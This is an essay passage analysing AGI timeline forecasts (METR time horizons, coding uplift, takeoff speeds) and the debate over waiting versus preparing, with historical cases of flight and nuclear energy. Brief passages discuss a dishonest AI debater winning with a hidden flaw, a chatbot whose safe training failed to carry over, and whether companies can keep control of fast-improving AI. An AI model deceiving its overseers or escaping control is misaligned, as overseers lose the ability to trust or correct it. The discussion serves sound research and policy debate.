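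The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses this method most. It forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they don't know which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. Earlier in the year, Kokotajlo had cut his median requirement from an 80% horizon of three years to one year because Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by 4 × log2(3) months, or about six months.

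Forecasters also disagree about the shape of the curve. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon would then reach a work year in 16 months and a career in 25. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 36 months (3.6 divided by 0.1), so the horizon would pass every finite threshold within three years. Something like this could happen if the skills that let an AI manage a ten-year task were nearly enough for a twenty-year one. Kwa and colleagues found that a plain exponential fitted the data to March 2025 much better than a curve of this kind, but those data cover only horizons up to about an hour.

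### How much the measurements can bear

The forecast date depends on the logarithm of the starting value, so even a large error in that value moves the date relatively little. METR (2026), in a March note on its modeling assumptions, said that the choice of tasks alone often leaves an estimate uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. A factor of two is one doubling, which moves the date by four to seven months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version he tried. He could not test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which might affect the doubling time more.

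The error is larger when the tasks are too easy for a model. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress.

Unequal doublings are harder to correct for. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Extrapolating from the whole record therefore includes a period of unusually easy doublings. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises with length roughly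 as METR assumed, so the more recent doublings are the better guide, at least for tasks of the lengths that people have tried.

Time horizons also depend on which tasks are counted. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic score, and METR found that AI systems do worse on messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated horizons with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

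This is a serious objection, but it shifts the forecast date less than Naam's title suggests. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work grew as fast as those on METR's tasks, they would lag by about a year and a half. The larger problem is that Naam found OpenAI's internal horizon growing much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the lag will keep growing, and a forecaster who uses METR's doubling time will have the wrong growth rate as well as the wrong starting point.

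AGI also covers far more than software. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon for some kind of work were a thousand times shorter than its horizon for software, it would need ten more doublings to reach the current software level, or three years at the recent pace.

### Speeding up the programmers

Because the choice of horizon was so uncertain, the AI Futures Project looked for other ways to set the threshold. Its AI Futures Model simulates the growth of "effective compute", computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms, and accounts for AI systems helping to make those improvements. To forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive, the modelers have to specify how much effective compute it requires. They first estimated this amount from time horizons alone, then added two alternatives in August 2026,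 coding uplift and revenue.

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so Lifland and colleagues extrapolate the uplift minus 1. They also give a simple version of the calculation that can be done by hand. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

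The threshold matters much less here. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds only three or four months. The present uplift matters more, and the evidence on it is poor. A METR study found that AI sped programmers up by a factor of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic employees gave answers that averaged 4. Starting from 1.04 instead of 4 would delay the Automated Coder's predicted arrival by 31 months. The new method is still an improvement, because the present uplift, though hard to measure, can be studied further in a way that the future cannot.

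The other alternative uses AI companies' revenue. Customers pay for what they use, so revenue reflects work they found valuable. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. But a forecaster still has to decide how much revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder.

Lifland and colleagues were surprised to find that all three methods gave similar dates, and took this as somewhat encouraging. It would be more so if different people had set the parameters. Their overall forecasts in August, which assumed that companies would go as fast as was technically feasible, were:

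| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasts give early dates within five months of each other, though their late dates are forty years apart. This is what forecasters mean when they say that a wide distribution can still be useful. A government preparing for a 10% chance of AGI would get nearly the same deadline from all three, and would not need to resolve their disagreement about 2070.

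However, the early dates are only as reliable as the model behind them. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after evidence of faster progress at Anthropic that even their most aggressive distribution had given less than a 4% chance. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They use the term for AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

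### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", Paul Christiano, who then worked on AI safety at OpenAI, gave a different kind of reason to expect warning. He argued, without offering a date, that the economy would change visibly before the most powerful systems arrived, because people usually manage to do a thing badly before they do it well. Before someone builds an AI that can run a whole company, someone will probably build one that can do half the jobs in it. If that AI is worth money, businesses will buy it and competitors will rush to improve it.

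Christiano predicted that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At its recent growth rate of about 3% a year, the world economy doubles in 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, which non-specialists would notice. If he is right, people who distrust every timeline can still watch output, and should have a few years' notice before the fastest changes.

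The prediction could fail even if AI improves smoothly. Yudkowsky, who debated Christiano about this in 2021, thought that regulation and slow adoption could keep AI from affecting output much until it was too late to matter. For example, a hospital may take five years to approve a system that its developers replace every six months. The prediction could also come true too late to warn of AGI, because the four-year doubling might begin only after AGI had arrived. A company might have AI that can do all intellectual work while builders are still putting up the factories and power stations that faster growth requires.

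Rapid gains inside a laboratory before release would weaken the argument most. A company whose AI can speed up AI research may prefer to use it for that before selling it. METR gave this worry some support in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimating that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, observed that if such acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That would leave no time for a four-year doubling first.

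Whether AI progress compounds depends on a loop, which Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides into three steps: more capable AI does more research work, that work adds to the total research effort, and the added effort produces more capable AI. He now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he used to, but has become only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating. His main doubt is about the second step, because researchers also need computation for their experiments, and extra labor may achieve little once that runs short. He thinks a doubling of speed without a shortage rules out the strictest version of this objection, but a shortage could still come later.

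Even very fast progress could be continuous for the people making it. Suppose a laboratory's best system doubles in some measured ability every month, and the laboratory releases a model every six months. Its researchers would see each doubling as it happened and could plan around it, while its customers would see a single jump by a factor of 64.

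## Two conclusions from an unknown date: wait, or prepare now

In early 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said that AI might turn evil hundreds or perhaps thousands of years from now, and added "I don't know". In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, wrote that several basic disputes about AI's future would probably stay open until it was too late to change course. Neither man claimed to know when AGI would arrive. Ng concluded that he should work on other things, while Irving concluded that AI development should pause now. Not knowing the date can't justify both conclusions, so each man must also be relying on some other assumption.

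### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng made his remark in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview that Robohub reposted in February 2015. He said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might one day die of pollution there, but nobody can do anything useful about it yet. His written version, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, adds that "we haven't even landed on the planet yet!"

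People usually quote this as a claim that AGI is distant, but Ng also told the interviewer that the danger was so far off that "I don't know how to productively work on that". In the same way, someone who foresaw plane crashes in 1850 could not have designed a flight recorder, because they wouldn't have known what it should record.

Ng thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms because people seemed to learn very differently from the systems he knew. English-to-Chinese translation programs had read nearly every text that existed in both languages, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people. Machine translation then improved enormously, largely thanks to the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and the gap closed in years rather than centuries. AI still needs far more text than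 a person does to learn a language.

His point about method has held up better. MIRI spent years on the mathematics of idealized reasoning agents, partly because nobody knew what an AGI would look like. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication because it thought technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017) described how to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs by asking people which of two short clips they preferred. Christiano's team developed this method on systems they could test, and OpenAI later used a version of it to train ChatGPT, which didn't exist when the paper was written.

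Irving described a less clear-cut case to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that makes a podcast. One proposal for supervising an AI that knows more than its supervisor is to have two AIs debate and let a person judge. Models are still bad at this and lose track of the argument after a few turns, so Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired at OpenAI, ran the experiment with people instead. They argued about physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes found that a dishonest debater could win with a long, plausible argument containing a flaw that neither side could locate. Researchers can evidently discover a problem years before the systems that will have it exist, which is more than Ng allowed, but according to Irving, nobody has a good solution to this one.

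Ng remains doubtful about AGI. In January 2026, he proposed a test in his newsletter The Batch in which a judge spends several days training an AI system for a job, then checks whether it works as well as a skilled person. He hoped a few public failures would reduce the hype.

### Present harms

Ng also thought that people were using talk of evil AI to whitewash a much more serious issue, the loss of jobs (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). In a 2020 article, Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, similarly called speculation about superintelligence a distraction from AI's effects on employment and from the risk that programs used in criminal sentencing and credit scoring would discriminate.

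The argument is strongest for sentencing and credit. Courts and banks were already using such programs, so a regulator could find out whom they harmed, write a rule and see whether it helped. A regulator can do none of this for a system that nobody has built. The argument is weaker for jobs. In 2015 Ng expected machines to displace workers much faster than industrialization had displaced farmers, which was also an undated forecast about future technology.

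*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports survey experiments with more than 10,000 people that tested whether worry about one danger crowds out worry about another. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. This counts against Etzioni's claim about public concern, but the experiments didn't cover staff and money. A ministry with six AI specialists still has to decide what they will work on.

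### Past alarms

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* in September 2017, a month before Yudkowsky's essay. He wrote that people had overestimated AI in the 1960s, in the 1980s and, he believed, again in 2017, though they probably underestimated its long-term effects. He criticized a prediction that the number of grounds and maintenance workers in the United States would fall from a million to 50,000 in ten to twenty years. Brooks pointed out that no robots were doing that work and that there had been no realistic demonstrations of it.

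He especially criticized people who extrapolate curves. The storage on a $400 iPod roughly doubled every year from 2002 to 2007, when it reached 160 gigabytes. Ten more doublings would have given 160,000 gigabytes in 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. The doubling stopped because customers had enough room for their music. Forecasters who extrapolate METR's time horizons have to consider whether that trend could stop for a similar reason, although it's hard to see why customers wouldn't want AI that can do longer jobs.

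There have been false alarms about danger as well as about progress. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would misuse it. It released the full version that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Seventy years of failed promises are a good reason to ignore the people who made them, but they lower the odds of AGI only as much as seventy years without AGI would have if nobody had promised anything. If a man predicts rain every morning and it stays dry for a month, you learn that he is a bad forecaster, but you learn about the climate only from the dry days. In Davidson's calculation, seventy years without AGI did not lower the odds very much.

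Brooks has kept to his view. In September 2025 he argued that the humanoid robots then attracting billions of dollars would not learn to use their hands well with the methods their makers had chosen.

### An event without a date

Brooks also doubted that superintelligence could surprise anyone. He wrote that less intelligent, merely annoying machines will arrive long before evil ones, and that people will change both the machines and the world along the way.

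Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed this into a full position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, building useful products, and getting people and institutions to adopt them. Adoption is slow, as it was with electric motors. Factory owners at first gained little by replacing their steam engines with motors. The gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged whole factories around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, however quickly the methods improve.

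A companion essay, *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. Everyone who saw a nuclear explosion knew that the weapon worked, and its consequences were immediate. The essay predicts no such moment for AGI. Some people could reasonably call an existing model AGI, and nothing in particular would follow. On this view, the search for AGI's date is misguided because there is no capability threshold at which the world suddenly changes.

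Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to build resilience now, for instance through incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which would help whether AI develops quickly or slowly. They oppose measures that make sense only if superintelligence is coming, such as restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies, because concentrating the technology could make society more fragile.

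Sarma and colleagues draw a similar line between capability, deployment and social transformation, and the 69-year gap between the survey medians shows how little a single date can mean. But even slow adoption may not take several decades. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance that AGI would spread through society in less than three years, and a 50% chance of less than ten.

The greater difficulty is that some uses of AI hardly depend on adoption. A hospital has to retrain its staff and satisfy its insurers, but an AI company can use its own model for research without anyone else's agreement. If METR is right that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast in October 2026 as before, AI sped up research there long before the rest of the economy had reorganized. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that faster research is not yet power over anything outside the laboratory. That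 is true, so much depends on whether companies can keep control of what they build, which is a question about safety more than dates.

### Etzioni's canaries

Etzioni was more specific than most people who favor waiting. In his 2020 article, which *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"* reproduces with objections, he named four warning signs and said the time to worry would be when they began to appear. He called them "canaries", after the birds that warned miners of gas.

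The first was an AI that formulates its own learning problems, like a teenager who wants to drive, notices that she parks badly and practices parking. The others were self-driving cars as good as human drivers, AI doctors that could handle the whole job, and an AI able to hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. Etzioni had told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do, but Alexa had no answer. He excluded victories at games because he credited those to the human engineers. He also excluded the full Turing test, in which a machine passes for a person in conversation, because passing it would mean that human-level AI had already arrived.

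By the end of 2026 the conversation canary is plainly dead, and has been since about 2023. His trophy question was a Winograd schema, and programs had come close to human scores on those before the article appeared. The driving canary is at least close to dead, since Waymo's cars carry paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, though not everywhere that a person can drive. AI systems now plan and run machine-learning experiments, though people arguably still choose the problems. The doctor canary is harder to judge, because the law seldom allows an AI to practice alone, whatever its ability.

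Etzioni wrote that Ng was right about Mars "until the canaries start dying", so his own rule seems to imply that serious preparation should have begun about three years ago. But in June 2023 he told The New York Times that "hypothetical" was a polite word for talk of existential risk. He may have had good reasons, since a chatbot can converse without being close to AGI. In that case, though, conversation was a poor choice of canary, and he found this out only after chatbots could already converse.

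Etzioni had also promised that there would be "ample time" after a canary died to design off-switches and decide which lines AI must not cross. The *Response* objects that he chose the canaries as signs that AGI was close, so he could hardly count on a long interval afterward. Whether these claims conflict depends on how long the work takes. If a canary dies ten years before AGI, there is time to do two years of work, but work that takes twenty years would finish ten years late. Etzioni estimated neither the length of the warning nor the length of the work. By contrast, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) estimated that the necessary research and coordination would take several decades, and called for an early start for that reason, even though it predicted human-level AI later than most AI scientists did.

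People who want to use canaries can at least choose them more carefully. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed asking experts for milestones, mapping how they depend on each other, and watching the ones that many others depend on. This would give people a reason to watch one milestone rather than another, though they still would not know how long after it AGI would arrive.

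### Aliens due in thirty years

The best-known argument for preparing early comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. If astronomers picked up radio signals, spotted a spaceship and worked out that aliens would land in thirty years, nobody would say that this was too far off to think about. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell has the aliens send an email saying they will arrive in thirty to fifty years, and humanity replies with an out-of-office message.

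Yudkowsky used the example in 2017 to argue that anyone who sincerely believes nothing useful can be done for the first twenty years should be able to produce a schedule of what to start and how long before the landing. A planner might want linguists to start at once, diplomats ten years before the landing, and the people who stock the shelters in the last two years. Yudkowsky concludes that someone who has no schedule and isn't alarmed by that is procrastinating and probably never looked hard for things to do today.

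This seems fair to me­tho­dical waiters and devastating for the rest.

Etzioni's canaries provide about half of such a schedule, since he said when to start and roughly what to work on, but not how long the work would take. The schedule is harder to write for AGI than for aliens because nobody can count back from an unknown arrival date. Its entries would have to be tied to observable events instead of years.

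Russell's example assumes that the aliens are coming and roughly when, but people dispute both points about AGI. It shows that thirty years' distance is no excuse for doing nothing, but not how much to do about something that may be ten or a hundred years away. The aliens will also land whatever anyone does, whereas AGI will arrive only if people build it, so humanity has the option to stop.

Yudkowsky advised people who still preferred to start later to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best scheme they could for making AGI safe, assuming technology like today's, and then to publish it. He expected the schemes to be bad, but he wanted people to be embarrassed if theirs had obviously taken less than two hours, and to avoid getting used to saying "later".

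### The law of continued failure

Yudkowsky doubted that governments would act sensibly even once the danger became obvious. He cited what he called the law of continued failure, using the example of a country that makes a nine-digit number the password to everyone's bank accounts and credit. A country incompetent enough to do that, he argued, won't be competent enough to change course after a disaster exposes a hundred million of the numbers. He evidently meant American Social Security numbers. A month before he wrote, the credit agency Equifax had announced a breach affecting some 143 million people, and American lenders still ask for the numbers today.

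He applied the same reasoning to AI. Authorities who would ignore aliens due in thirty years are making several mistakes, and an uncertain sign that the aliens might arrive in five years will not correct them all. The *Response* makes a related point with an example from early 2020. By the logic of canaries, a government could cut spending on pandemic preparation until a local outbreak began to spread, and start spending then.

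In other historical cases, a massive and obvious failure was followed by a quick correction. The *Titanic* carried lifeboats for about half the people on board, which British rules allowed. It sank in April 1912, and by January 1914 an international conference had agreed on a convention that required lifeboat places for everyone.

Yudkowsky allowed for such cases when he said that a system can recover if it already does most things right and fails at only one or two steps. Shipping may have been such a system. But the law is hard to test unless someone can tell beforehand which kind of system it is, because any institution that recovers can be judged fairly competent in hindsight. The law is more useful as a warning about the odds of recovery. AI safety has no remedy as simple as lifeboats, which were already known and which any shipyard could supply.

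Taken strictly, the law would also count against preparing now, since authorities too incompetent to respond to a sign are unlikely to respond to an essay. But Yudkowsky was mainly addressing individuals, who can start work without waiting for their governments to improve.

### Acting before the disputes end

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for TIME, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He uses the figure to convey that several fundamental debates about AI are unresolved, not as a precise estimate. He thinks people will have to act without resolving those debates, and he expects what they do in the next two to ten years to decide the outcome.

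Open debates do not by themselves make the odds even. Irving says that survival depends on AI's capacities, its motivations and human actions. Suppose each has an independent, even chance of going badly. The chance that everyone dies is then one in eight if all three must go badly, and seven in eight if any one is enough. The 50% therefore has to come from a view about how the three factors combine, and Irving goes on to argue for one. His call for a pause doesn't depend on the exact number, since most people would want to stop and think even at one in eight.

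Irving's more important claim is that waiting will not settle the disputes. He told 80,000 Hours that everything companies know about making AI behave comes from systems weaker than people in many ways, and that nobody can be sure it will hold for stronger ones. At DeepMind, for example, he worked on a chatbot called Sparrow. The team trained it not to give racist answers to factual questions, then trained it to write poetry, and found that it would write racist poems. Irving recalled sketching this disagreement on blackboards in 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic. Amodei expected good behavior to carry over to more capable systems, while Irving was less sure, and they still disagree.

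This is a direct reply to Ng and Etzioni, who assume that people will know more about how to make AGI safe when it is closer. People will certainly know more about the systems of the day, but Irving worries that the crucial evidence concerns systems beyond human ability and will become available only when someone has built one. When asked what the right time to slow down would be, he said "already". He also thought it would be hard for a company to slow down alone, though agreement among fewer than ten people might be enough.

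In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) goes further and asks governments to impose a ban without waiting for another warning shot.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and more than a hundred experts contribute to, calls the policymaker's problem an "evidence dilemma". According to the 2026 edition, published in February, AI's abilities grow quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report doesn't favor either course, and the dilemma supports Narayanan and Irving equally. A government can ease the dilemma by getting evidence sooner, for example by requiring companies to test their models and disclose the results, though if Irving is right,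 some of the evidence can't be obtained sooner.

Governments can also act at different times on different measures. Sarma and colleagues suggest matching each measure to the evidence that bears on it. Security rules should depend on what AI can do, help for displaced workers can depend on what happens in the labor market, and investment in innovation should continue whatever the timeline. They compare this to defense planning, in which officials prepare for an attack without first agreeing on its probability. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes another RAND paper that treats uncertainty as a reason to spend now on things that keep options open, such as ways to verify an international agreement that hasn't been signed yet and emergency plans that may never be used.

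### What follows from not knowing

Not knowing when AGI will arrive is no reason to believe that it is far off or that it is near. Ng said he didn't know, then behaved as if it were centuries away. If he really had no idea, he should have given some probability to the next twenty years. Yudkowsky's argument also counts against confident predictions that AGI will arrive soon.

People who now call for urgent action usually rely on estimates of when AGI will arrive, as well as on uncertainty about the date. *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* reports that Irving thinks full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. In *The Problem*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. These estimates are much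 more definite than "tomorrow or in several decades". Anyone who rejects them has a reason to reject some of the urgency, but not the case for starting work that takes decades.

Etzioni thought that preparing for an improbable disaster was a modern Pascal's wager. The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should act as if God exists, however unlikely that is, because the penalty for being wrong is infinite. Etzioni objected that such reasoning can justify almost anything, including the opposite conduct, since there might be a god who punishes Christians. He is right about infinite penalties and tiny probabilities, but the *Response* points out that people buckle their seatbelts and insure their houses against events less likely than AGI arriving soon. US fire departments attend a fire in roughly one home in 400 each year, while Davidson's simplest calculation gave AGI a yearly chance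 of about one in 364. AGI's arrival is not itself a disaster, so the comparison shows only that the probability isn't small enough to make preparing for it a Pascal's wager.

People can also dismiss a forecast and think they have dismissed the risk. In 2016 Etzioni asked fellows of a leading AI society when superintelligence would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to twenty-five years, 67.5% chose more than twenty-five, and 25% said never. Etzioni treated more than twenty-five years as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and published the results under a headline denying that experts saw superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity.

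Etzioni had asked the experts when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat. Dafoe and Russell pointed this out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, and Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" despite being worried. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* Etzioni was attacking, might have given the same answer, since he thought that surveys of experts gave too little weight to late dates. Dafoe and Russell noted that the same data would have supported the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. It would also be a mistake to infer danger from an early date. Somebody could be certain that AGI will arrive in 2028 and think it perfectly safe, and being right about the date would not show that he was wrong about the safety.

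Katja Grace (2021), who led the surveys of AI researchers, rejects the choice between acting now, before one is convinced, and waiting for an alarm that won't come. She doubts that people are waiting for an alarm. She thinks they are waiting for the usual response to a danger, in which evidence accumulates, discussion grows, and a few brave people speak early despite the embarrassment. Each person can decide when to act during this process. She compares this to a society that believes the world is flat. No single event will make everyone agree that it is round, but argument and evidence can still convince people. It would be odd for someone to start believing it merely because no such event will ever happen.

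She agrees with Yudkowsky that the process is biased, because people act less on a risk when others are watching. She proposes correcting for the bias. Suppose an official would order a review at a 10% chance of disaster if the decision were private, but at 20% if he had to defend it to colleagues. He should then use the 10% threshold. The official could also use a test from Yudkowsky's essay and imagine that everyone else shares his estimate and agrees on what to do about it. If he would then no longer hesitate, the estimate was not the reason for his hesitation.

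Correcting for social pressure can go wrong because the pressure differs between groups. People in a government department may be embarrassed to look frightened, while people who have spent ten years worrying about AI may be embarrassed to look calm. Someone who moves from one group to the other would have to correct in the opposite direction, and would probably be slow to realize it.

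## Whether experts foresaw powered flight and nuclear energy

Yudkowsky's historical evidence for his forecasting claim comes mostly from two inventions. He writes that in 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. He also writes that in 1939, three years before Enrico Fermi ran a nuclear chain reaction, Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain one.

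Both stories are roughly true, but in the original accounts Wright's remark looks less like a forecast than it does in the essay, and Fermi's looks less like a mistake. The same accounts also contain episodes that support Yudkowsky's argument better than the two he chose.

### A bad summer at Kitty Hawk

*Great Aviation Quotes*, a collection, traces Wright's remark to a speech he gave in Paris on 5 November 1908, when he accepted a gold medal from the Aéro-Club de France. Joking at his own expense, he said he had told Orville seven years earlier, in 1901, that "men would not fly for 50 years", and that the shock of being so wrong had made him avoid all predictions since. According to the same collection, he also told the audience that aviation was certain to have a magnificent future. In another version of the remark, he said on the way home from Kitty Hawk that man would not fly within a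 thousand years.

Wilbur Wright was ready to give up that August. The brothers' new glider performed worse in several respects than the previous year's, and they had begun to suspect that the published tables of air pressure were wrong. When they twisted the wings to raise one side, that side sometimes dropped instead. Octave Chanute, an engineer who had watched some of the flights, told the brothers that their results were better than anyone else's and that they should continue.

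On 18 September 1901, about a month after leaving Kitty Hawk, Wilbur told the Western Society of Engineers in Chicago that the main unsolved problem was how to balance and steer, and that the age of flying machines would arrive once somebody solved it (*Some Aeronautical Experiments*, 1901). Orville meanwhile made a wind tunnel out of an old starch box to check the tables. On 17 December 1903 they made four powered flights, the longest of 852 feet.

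Someone who really expected to wait fifty years, let alone a thousand, would have given up on flight. The remark fits Yudkowsky's view that people give such numbers to express a feeling. But it's weak evidence that Wright couldn't have made a better forecast if he had tried. Within weeks he could name the main unsolved problem, which Yudkowsky thinks people can seldom do until the work is nearly done. He gave the engineers no date, though, and they couldn't have known that he had named the right problem.

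People further from the work made worse predictions. In Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers*, Wilbur recalls that people treated human flight as "the standard of impossibility". On 9 October 1903, two days after Samuel Langley's full-size flying machine failed, *The New York Times* suggested that a working one might take one million to ten million years. The Wrights flew theirs 69 days later. The newspaper had relied on Langley's failure, even though his unmanned models had flown more than half a mile in 1896.

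Yudkowsky adds that esteemed intellectuals were still calling such flight impossible four years after the Wrights had done it. Some of the doubt at that time was about the Wrights' claims rather than the possibility of flight. A note to the letter *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright* translates remarks from November 1907 in which the French aviation promoter Ernest Archdeacon said he increasingly doubted that the brothers had been first. He was speaking just after Henri Farman's flight in France, so he can hardly have doubted that people could fly.

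The Wrights had encouraged such doubts by keeping their machine out of sight while they looked for buyers. Historic Wings' *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance* (2016) takes its title from a skeptical 1906 Scientific American article, but also describes a warmer response from people who wanted the brothers to demonstrate the machine across the Atlantic. In May 1908, after the brothers flew in front of reporters, Scientific American conceded that there could be "no further doubt", according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Thousands of people watched Wilbur fly in France later that year. Air & Space's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird* reports Orville's remark that scarcely anyone had believed in flight before seeing it. This long disbelief supports Yudkowsky's social claim more than his forecasting claim, because powered flight had already been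 achieved.

### Moonshine

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that people who hoped to get power from atoms were talking moonshine. Yudkowsky compares this to AI researchers' complaints that the public doesn't appreciate how hard their work is. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of reactions to the discovery of fission, says Rutherford was probably irritated but also had an argument.

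The year before, two physicists in his laboratory had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts (a unit of energy), but only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus. If each proton carried a million electron volts, the experiment used about six million times as much energy as the splits released. Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, compares getting power this way to fueling an engine with antimatter made at the CERN laboratory, and calls Rutherford's judgment perfectly reasonable.

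In the fullest version of the remark, Rutherford limited his claim to what people could do "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". Newspapers soon dropped the qualification. Two days later, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported simply that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine. The newspapers may not have been entirely at fault, since a biography of Rutherford has him adding that people would probably never control atomic energy well enough to sell it. In January 1936, though, he told an audience that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could find a cheap way to produce them.

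Rutherford was taking part in an argument that had gone on for three decades. Badash and colleagues collected views from both optimists and pessimists, so their history is a better sample of expert opinion than one famous quotation.

| Year | Who | View of usable atomic energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1922 | Vladimir Vernadsky, mineralogist | Inevitable, perhaps soon, perhaps after a century |
| 1924 | J. B. S. Haldane, biochemist | Will come, but after travel to the moon |
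| 1933 | Ernest Lawrence, physicist | Uncertain; a matter of better "marksmanship" |
| 1934 | Lev Landau, physicist | Possible if a neutron reaction releases more neutrons |
| 1935 | Frédéric Joliot-Curie, physicist | Scientists will learn to make explosive chain reactions |
| 1935 | Arthur Eddington, astrophysicist | No more than a dream for idle moments |
| 1936 | Niels Bohr, physicist | More remote as knowledge advances |

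None of these men gave a definite date that turned out to be right. Vernadsky's answer is almost exactly the "tomorrow or in several decades" that Yudkowsky expects from the best forecasters. Landau correctly said what would have to be true, but not when anyone would discover it.

Bohr's view is better evidence for Yudkowsky's argument than anything Wright or Fermi said. Bohr understood the nucleus about as well as anyone alive, and learning more had made him more pessimistic. He also gave his view in a considered address, while Wright made his remark on a train when he was discouraged. Physicists discovered fission less than three years after Bohr's address.

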